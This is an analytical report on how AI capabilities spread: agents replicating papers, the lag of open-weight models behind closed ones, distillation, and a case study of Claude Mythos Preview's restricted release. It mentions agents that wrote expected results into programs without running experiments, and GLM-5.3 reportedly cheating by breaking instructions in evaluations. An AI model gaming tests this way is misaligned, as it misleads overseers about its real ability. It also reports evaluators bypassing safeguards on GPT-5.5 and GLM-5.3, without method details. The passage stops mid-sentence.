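In August 2026 the company Inherent introduced Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026) removed one figure from a paper and asked agents to run an experiment that would recreate it. The agents had 60 minutes and one seventh of an Nvidia H200 processor. If the original experiment was too large, they had to design a faithful smaller version. Falck and colleagues ran each agent eight times per task and averaged the scores.

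Every agent scored lower on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because training data contains less discussion of newer papers, and because newer experiments use more computing power and are harder to run at a smaller scale. If the first explanation is right, scores on older papers overstate what agents can do with the text alone. Papers on language models, the kind most relevant to frontier AI, were among the hardest to reproduce.

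Inherent also trained its own agent, Faraday, a model with 27 billion parameters that directs OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. On 60 per cent of the test tasks, which came from scientific fields outside its training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. On some of the tasks where Faraday's lead was largest, the other agents had written the expected result into the program instead of running the experiment.

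However, Inherent had trained Faraday to score well with the same kind of automated judge that graded the test. On a set of difficult cases, the judge's rankings correlated only weakly with those of human experts (0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts also agreed only weakly with one another (0.30), so the quality of a scaled-down replication is partly a matter of opinion.

These tasks use far less computing than training a frontier model. Sixty minutes on a seventh of a processor is about 0.14 processor-hours. DeepSeek's two main reinforcement-learning runs for R1 used about 142,000, roughly a million times as many, not counting the base model's training. Falck and colleagues also tried eight larger tasks with up to eight processors for eight hours, or 64 processor-hours, which is less than 1/2,000 of what the R1 runs used.

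The tests also leave out private data. An agent that can rebuild a method from a public paper cannot recreate a drug company's unpublished protein structures. The tests also don't include months of engineering on thousands of chips, where much of the work is dealing with faults like those in Meta's OPT run. They include only published methods, and the developers of o1 and IsoDDE published very little about theirs.

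### Cheap labour and scarce chips

In 2025, an attempt by o1 to reproduce one PaperBench paper cost about $400, plus $66 for grading, much less than two days of a specialist's time. Agents have improved since then, so reproducing small experiments may soon need little human labour. Nobody has measured how this would affect the spread of frontier models, but Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 can be used for a rough calculation.

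Computing cost 16 times as much as salaries on an average project, so free labour would have saved about 6 per cent of the total. Greater skill could save much more by reducing the computing bill. If agents made the less experienced team in Cottier's example as efficient as the expert team, at the same rental price, its computing bill would fall from $8.6 million to about $2.1 million. But agents would have to be good at large-scale engineering, which the tests do not measure.

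Companies and governments with plenty of chips and too few engineers would probably gain most. More of them would enter Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, and a laboratory that published a paper would gain less time by withholding the code. Capabilities that need little computing, such as those of the small reasoning models that outsiders trained on R1's answers for a few dollars, could spread almost as soon as someone described them.

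For larger models, chips would still limit how many ideas a group could try. Agents could write the code for every published change to the transformer within days, but each of Zhao and colleagues' smaller training runs used eight chips for about 16 hours, and one change that seemed to work in those runs failed in the larger ones. Chips would also limit a group trying to guess a secret method. DeepSeek tried two approaches to reasoning that failed before it published R1. With agents writing the code, it could have prepared many more, but it would still have needed chips to find out which one worked.

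## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Experiments on reproducing papers test one way that capabilities spread. Developers of open-weight models can use every way at once, including published methods, new staff, their own research and the outputs of other companies' models. The time they take to match the best closed models is therefore the closest thing to a general measure of the lag. It also indicates when anyone will be able to download a capability and run it without its developer's safeguards. Most estimates since 2023 put the lag at three to ten months, and much of the variation comes from how people measure it.

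### Points and months on one index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On a graph of the best score over time, closed models form one rising line and open models a lower one. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points on a given date, and the horizontal distance is how long open models take to reach a score after closed models do.

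In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the horizontal gap had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023 (90 per cent interval 1.1 to 5.3), though it gave the figure as "3 months" in its headline. The vertical gap averaged 7 points. The gap varied widely over that period. Open models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

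For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, or 8 points. For each day in that period, it took the best open model so far and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rises to six months.

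One week in April shows how a new closed model can affect the two gaps differently. On 20 April Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, had scored 153.5, so under the strict rule the horizontal gap was at least five months. The best closed model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, had scored 157.7, which made the vertical gap 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The vertical gap rose to 7.8 points, while the horizontal gap grew by only three days.

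The 8-point gap can also be used to check the estimates in months. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. That is closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four. The apparent increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had changed its method.

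### Starting and stopping a clock

Another method measures the lag on each benchmark separately, using a series of threshold scores, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between a closed model first passing it and an open model first doing so.

On the science test GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed the 70 per cent threshold on 12 September 2024 with a score of 73.3 per cent, and DeepSeek's R1 passed it on 20 January 2025 with 71.5 per cent, according to the developers' own figures. The lag at that threshold was therefore 130 days, or 4.3 months, although R1 still scored slightly lower than o1-preview. The full o1 had passed 75 per cent in December with a score of 75.7 per cent. R1 did not reach that threshold, so the lag there continued to grow after its release.

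Those 4.3 months could count as the gap in September 2024, the closed model's date, or in January 2025, the open model's date. The forward-looking gap, dated to the closed model, is how long open models will take to match what is new now, while the backward-looking gap, dated to the open model, is how long ago closed models first reached the performance that anyone can now download.

The forward-looking question is usually more interesting, but nobody can answer it fully for recent closed models, because open models have not yet passed many of the same thresholds. Suppose closed models pass three thresholds in January, and by June an open model has passed only one of them, after three months. Averaging only the completed gaps gives three months. The other two gaps have already lasted five months, so the true average must be at least 4.3 months. Raff had the same problem with papers he had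 not yet managed to reproduce. Backward-looking measurements avoid this bias because every gap they include is complete, but they don't show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

In 2026 analysts applied the backward-looking version to 17 benchmarks and obtained about 110 data points. Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not public. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

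The method depends on knowing which model passed a threshold first, but few benchmarks include results for every important model. The analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether a missing model would probably have changed each result, and sometimes overruled it. The first model to pass a threshold may also have had a lucky run. Since benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open ones, a lucky early pass is more likely to come from a closed model, which could make the gap look larger.

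### Tests by two governments

Government institutes have run their own tests, mainly to learn how long defenders have before a hazardous capability becomes available without safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

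AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks that tested skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model that was five months older.

AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a whole 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyberattacks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track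 of a long plan rather than because it lacks the skill for the next step.

AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warned that its results apply only to cyber abilities. Open models had not yet matched the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April, and AISI cautioned that its results can't be used to predict whether they soon will.

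The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. Overall, the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind.

CAISI combined 15 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

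p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rescales ability so that a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance. Hard questions therefore still distinguish two models that both answer nearly all the easy ones.

### The estimates together

Three other measurements cover different uses. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, includes a cyber index on which the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. It also includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which the lag was about seven months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on agentic work, meaning long tasks such as programming and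 web research in which the model uses other software.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that anyone with a single top gaming processor, costing under $2,500, could run models at home that matched the best performance of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers tune small models to particular benchmarks more often than large ones.

| Measure | Published | Lag |
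|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, January 2023 to October 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months (3.5 before rounding) |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| Score thresholds, nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Score thresholds, eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
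| AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI's overall score | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues' agentic tests | August 2026 | 4.8 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI's furniture test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate for one gaming processor | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

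### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private benchmarks. The questions in public tests are on the web, so developers can train on them by accident or create training tasks that closely resemble them. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public tests make the gap look too small. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its estimate of four months may be too low.

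CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 seem to fit this explanation. Z.ai said the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Axios also said, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), that it matched models like Opus 4.8 on agentic work. But CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. The table gives the scores in per cent.

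| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking a browser's software) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

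Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, however. ExploitBench is public, yet GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 on it, and the gap was similar on PortBench. Both tests are hard, whereas all three models score near the maximum on mathematics and science tests. Some of the difference between public and private results may therefore come from difficulty, since a test can't show which model is ahead when they all score near the maximum.

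Other errors make open models look worse than they are. To keep private questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. If a host sets up a model incorrectly, the model's scores can drop without the evaluator noticing. CAISI avoided this by downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running the model on its own servers. It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks there, so poor hosting does not explain the PortBench result. Some private tests may also favour closed models. OpenAI had access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark, and companies that test closed models through an online service expose the questions to the models' developers.

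Closed models that no outsider has tested cause errors in the other direction. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes withhold their best models. Developers also have their models for some time before releasing them. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Open developers also wait between training and release, so only the difference between the two waits should count towards the gap.

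Even private benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can check, and companies can train on similar ones. Closed developers have more business customers and more feedback from real work, so the gap in everyday use may be larger than any of these estimates. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher in some of their comparisons. They attributed this partly to the software around Fable 5, which is a real advantage for users but little evidence that the model itself is better.

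### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work), each of which began when a closed developer jumped ahead. For each era, they used benchmarks from that period to measure how long open models took to match the first closed leader. By their account, this time has halved with each era.

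The result depends on which models are used to measure the lag in each era. R1 scored 12.1 points below o1 on the tests used, so the lag was measured to R1's updated version in May 2025, which made it 8.5 months. On mathematics alone, R1 had matched o1 in about half that time. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2 had scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured against GPT-5.2, the lag fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months to 6. With only three eras to compare, one such choice can determine whether the lag appears to have halved.

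The policy researcher Shayne Longpre also thinks the gap is shrinking. He suggested to Fast Company Middle East that this is because much progress now comes from training a finished model further, or from using more computing time when it answers, rather than from building a larger one. The threshold analysis, however, found that the gap has grown since R1. Both findings could be right, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long it takes to match the first model of an era, and by then the closed developers have usually advanced further.

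The choice of scale can also determine whether the gap appears to grow. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compared a developer whose training budget grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms help both. If C₀ is the computing power at the start, the rich developer has b^t·C₀ of effective computing power after t years and the poor one a^t·C₀, with b larger than a. The gap on a performance measure P eventually disappears if

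P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t grows.

They proved that this always happens when P has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on a benchmark. If P has no maximum and grows smoothly, the gap disappears only when P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of C, which itself grows extremely slowly.

Suppose that a closed model fails 1 per cent of tasks and an open one 4 per cent, and that a few years later the rates are 0.1 and 0.8 per cent. The gap in their benchmark scores has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 0.7. But the closed model has gone from one failure in 100 tasks to one in 1,000, while the open model has gone from one in 25 to one in 125. For a user who needs long stretches without a mistake, the closed model's lead has doubled, from four times as many tasks per failure to eight times as many.

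A lag in months is less sensitive to this problem, because changing the scale does not change the date on which a model passes a given level. In Fogelson and colleagues' set-up, the lag grows even while the benchmark scores converge. If the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year and the follower's fourfold, the follower needs 1.66 years to reach what the leader had after one year and 3.32 years to reach what the leader had after two, so the lag grows from 8 months to 16. Real open developers have also raised their budgets, which may be why their measured lag has stayed much steadier.

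### Distillation

Distillation is the most disputed explanation for how open developers keep up. Usually, a developer collects a stronger model's written answers, discards the bad ones, and trains its own model on the rest. Strictly, the term means training on the probabilities the stronger model gives to every possible next word. These contain more information than the text alone, but outside customers usually cannot see them.

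Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). DeepSeek had earlier denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1, but that denial does not settle whether it used Claude.

The amount of text could have been large enough to matter. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained 10,000 tokens, as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggested, the total would be at least 100 billion tokens, or about 25 times as much.

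Outsiders have also looked for signs of copying by comparing the words that each model uses unusually often. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on output from OpenAI's models to training on output from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might contain data from DeepSeek's. Similar word choices could also come from training on web pages that other models wrote.

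Epoch's newsletter examines how much computing power distillation could save a company that has a tenth as much as its rivals. It tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing needed several times over, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so it must account for only part of the saving. OpenAI probably distilled its small models from its larger ones, and users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time.

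How much ability a distilled model loses when it is made smaller depends on the test. DeepSeek distilled R1 into models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the larger model scored 94.3 per cent and the smaller one 83.9. On the harder AIME, they scored 72.6 and 28.9 per cent. Epoch adds that a company aiming at broad reasoning ability probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

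### Computing power, staff and published methods

Open models trail closed ones by roughly as much as we would expect from their developers' smaller supply of computing power, if greater efficiency makes up part of the difference. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The trends estimated by Ho and colleagues imply that effective computing power at the frontier doubled about every three and a half months. A follower with the same methods and a tenth of the computing would then be 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months, behind. If distillation and other shortcuts reduced the computing it needed by a factor of four, it would be 1.3 doublings, or about 4.6 months, behind. The trends predate reasoning models and the factor of four is only an example, but the result is close to the measured lags.

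Skilled staff help open developers, though the leading closed developers probably have the advantage in staff too. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, invented a form of attention that uses less memory. A shortage of chips may even encourage such work, since less is lost when a risky experiment fails on a small training run. But the leaders can run more experiments, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living, according to Epoch AI.

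Copying published or guessed methods saves followers some of the cost of research. A company that is already close can also do it very quickly. Epoch's newsletter repeats a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's approach to reasoning within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. But even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final runs, so they evidently cannot copy everything they need. Leaders can also copy from followers, and open models make this easy.

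Some of these causes could soon widen the lag, while others could narrow it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its growth at fourfold a year. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chinese companies may still get more chips by renting them abroad, smuggling them or making their own.

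The gap between open and closed models also depends on which developers publish their weights. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model with an ECI score of 155.1, just below the 155.3 of Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. If Meta had published the weights, the open lag would have fallen at once to about two months, although nobody's ability to build such a model would have changed. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all withheld the weights of their next models, the lag would grow just as suddenly.

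### Followers that depend on a leader

A short lag shows that followers can match a leader they can watch, copy and often query, but it doesn't show how fast they would have progressed without one. Suppose a leader builds a model 8 ECI points above the best open one and keeps its existence secret. If open developers can improve by 14 points a year on their own, they will reach its level in about seven months. If half of that pace comes from the leader's new models and ideas, they will need about 14 months. The lag would have been the same in both cases before the secrecy began, so we can't use it to tell which case we are in.

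Some of the history suggests that open-weight developers depend on closed ones. According to Cloutier and colleagues, a closed developer starts each era with a new advance, which the others then work out and replicate. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that each Western advance gives Chinese laboratories another model to distil, though it also says they have excellent researchers and strong models of their own.

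But DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so open developers also produce ideas that a leader might have needed. And companies with the most computing power would probably make many of the first advances even if others could have made them slightly later. There would be stronger evidence if a leader demonstrated a capability but refused customers access to the model. Followers would then know the capability was possible but have no outputs to train on. If they still caught up at the usual speed, distillation would seem less important than its critics claim, though knowing the capability existed could still have helped them.

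## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: restricted access and what followed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was much better than earlier ones at writing exploits, programs that use security flaws in software. Anthropic published test results but no method, and let only selected organisations use the model, so rivals had no description to work from and no outputs to train on. OpenAI still released a model with similar test scores 16 days later, and in August Z.ai announced an open-weight model that came fairly close.

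### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the access programme, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, possibly including some who were careless about safety, and wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as possible before then. The delay had a more definite purpose than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, because attackers can't use a flaw once its fix is installed.

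Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan a general release of Mythos Preview, but hoped eventually to offer equally capable models to everyone, with safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. It intended to test those safeguards on a less capable model first.

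Fortune reported in March, before the announcement, that Anthropic was testing the model, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* mentions that some critics suspected Anthropic restricted the model because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers. That and Anthropic's stated reason could both have played a part, and either would have kept the model from most users.

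### A match after 16 days

AISI tested Mythos Preview on the simulated company network it later used to compare open and closed models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

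OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The Decoder reported that AISI first recorded 2 complete attacks by GPT-5.5 in 10 runs. On separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6, a difference within the margin of error. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved later in development). The table gives the results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with the earlier Mythos results for comparison. The second network simulates an industrial control system.

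| Model | Company network | Industrial network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 runs | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs per model are too few to show that six successes rather than three reflect a real difference in ability. If two equally good models completed nine of 20 runs between them, chance alone would split those nine at least as unevenly as six to three about 37 per cent of the time. But the result on the industrial network also favours the newer checkpoint. The difference between checkpoints affects when GPT-5.5 can be said to have matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the stronger version as the one that Glasswing participants received. GPT-5.5 had therefore matched an earlier version, probably not the one Anthropic was withholding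 from the public.

Other closed models reached the stronger version's level during the summer. A joint assessment published on 23 July, three and a half months after Anthropic's announcement, found that the best publicly released ones completed the company network in 6 and 7 of 10 runs (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Some of those models, though, may have been Anthropic's own.

### Was it diffusion?

Sixteen days is too short for OpenAI to have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's announcement. Even the Fortune report came less than two months before GPT-5.5, and a new training run alone can take longer than that. OpenAI could have used the news to adjust the last stage of training or to choose a release date, but it must already have done most of the work.

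According to The Decoder, AISI regards the skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, so it also doesn't seem to have depended on a secret method for cyberattacks. Every leading laboratory was pursuing those improvements, largely with the kind of reinforcement learning that o1 had made prominent. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Because two companies made the jump in the same month, a shared cause seems likely.

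GPT-5.5 is therefore better evidence of multiple discovery than Moonshot's and DeepSeek's simultaneous reasoning models, whose developers had four months to react to o1. The announcement of Mythos Preview came too late to have contributed much to GPT-5.5. But earlier diffusion probably helped Anthropic and OpenAI reach the same result at about the same time, because both had drawn on the same published research and staff could have carried ideas between them.

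Anthropic's choice delayed public access by at most 16 days for the level of capability that both models reached. Keeping its own model private could not stop OpenAI from offering GPT-5.5 to customers through ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming service, though with safeguards against misuse. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a way around those safeguards that worked on every malicious request it tried. OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

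### How large was the jump?

Some sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, because the release of GPT-5.5, which scored about as well, had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI examined the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw and writing an exploit for a known one, both of which an attacker needs to do.

The jump was clear for exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a cyber version of its capabilities index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). The two models had looked equal partly because some evaluators tested the earlier Mythos checkpoint, and partly because both scored near the maximum on many older tests.

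The evidence on finding flaws was less conclusive. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above its 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used as examples. Recognising a flaw is easier when the model is shown the right piece of code, but defenders can run many cheap searches at once.

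The software library curl provided a harder test, since its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. He did think the number of false alarms was low, and Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, also observed this. Epoch AI attributes the low number partly to the model's skill at exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real.

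If Epoch AI is right, restricting Mythos Preview withheld more from attackers than from defenders. Defenders outside the programme could have found many flaws with an older model and enough money, although checking them would have taken more work. The restriction would have kept a real advance in developing exploits from attackers. That makes it easier to justify, but it also means Project Glasswing's results owed less to the new model than the number of flaws found suggests.

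### Kimi K3 without public Mythos outputs

Open-weight developers could not query Mythos Preview, so their progress might help show how much they depend on distillation. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights 11 days later. UK AISI / CAISI found that K3 completed the company network test in 1 of 10 runs, less than four months after Mythos Preview first completed it. K3 reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

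The gap was larger on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on a browser's software, which gives partial credit for progress towards full control. K3 scored 32 per cent but did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. K3's average on the network is therefore a better guide to its ability than its single complete run. As TechInformed noted, that run did not show how reliably K3 could attack real company networks. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating was based on ExploitBench alone.

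The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weaker cyber scores. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Claude's answers would contain few useful examples. A model trained on those answers could become good at programming and general tasks without learning much about exploits.

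This is consistent with the scores, but Moonshot may have trained K3 less on security tasks. Events at Z.ai a month later make the second explanation more plausible.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time Z.ai would test and strengthen the safeguards and give selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company said the release would benefit defenders and that its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the weights once they were published.

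Z.ai had built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives the scores below, which come from Z.ai's own tests. CyberGym measures how well models confirm known flaws.

| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | – | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open after the delay | 84.5% | 54.4% |
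| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3's narrow lead on CyberGym is not very informative, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have effectively reached the maximum score. The ExploitBench result is more useful. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but its score for exploiting them more than doubled in two months, which the company had not intended. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent in CAISI's July test, so GLM-5.3 may have overtaken GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws within four months, if the two set-ups were comparable. GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5, a June model that Epoch AI considers only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

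Such a large gain from extra training on security tasks suggests that Z.ai did not need Mythos Preview's outputs. Z.ai could still have had help from other companies' models, because GPT-5.5 had been public since April and its safeguards were imperfect. Z.ai also knew from Anthropic's announcement that much higher scores were possible.

Evaluators disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (29 September 2026) that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". They bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, using simple methods that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous. But the researchers also cite CAISI's 17 September assessment, which found GLM-5.3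 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a more cautious estimate, based on Epoch AI's cyber index. A lag of 6 to 7 months would put GLM-5.3's level before Mythos Preview if counted back from the August launch, or at about the same time if counted back from October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 30 October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, but cheated by breaking its instructions in separate evaluations. The cheating is a reason to be careful with scores that count only correct answers.

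The results suggest that an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview about five months after the announcement, though it probably still wrote weaker exploits. That lag is within the range AISI had measured for earlier open models, so keeping the outputs private doesn't seem to have made it much longer than usual.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's welfare model is based on the principle that withholding an AI model delays only those who lack another route to a similar capability. A state's hackers may have several routes, including theft and distillation, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually has fewer. If well-resourced attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction can lengthen the period in which those attackers have the capability and the defenders do not.

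A developer can try to prevent this by giving some defenders the model first. That provides a useful head start only if the defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. Getting access, or even finding a flaw, isn't enough. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish deploying protection, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window before public release. The chance of a useful head start is

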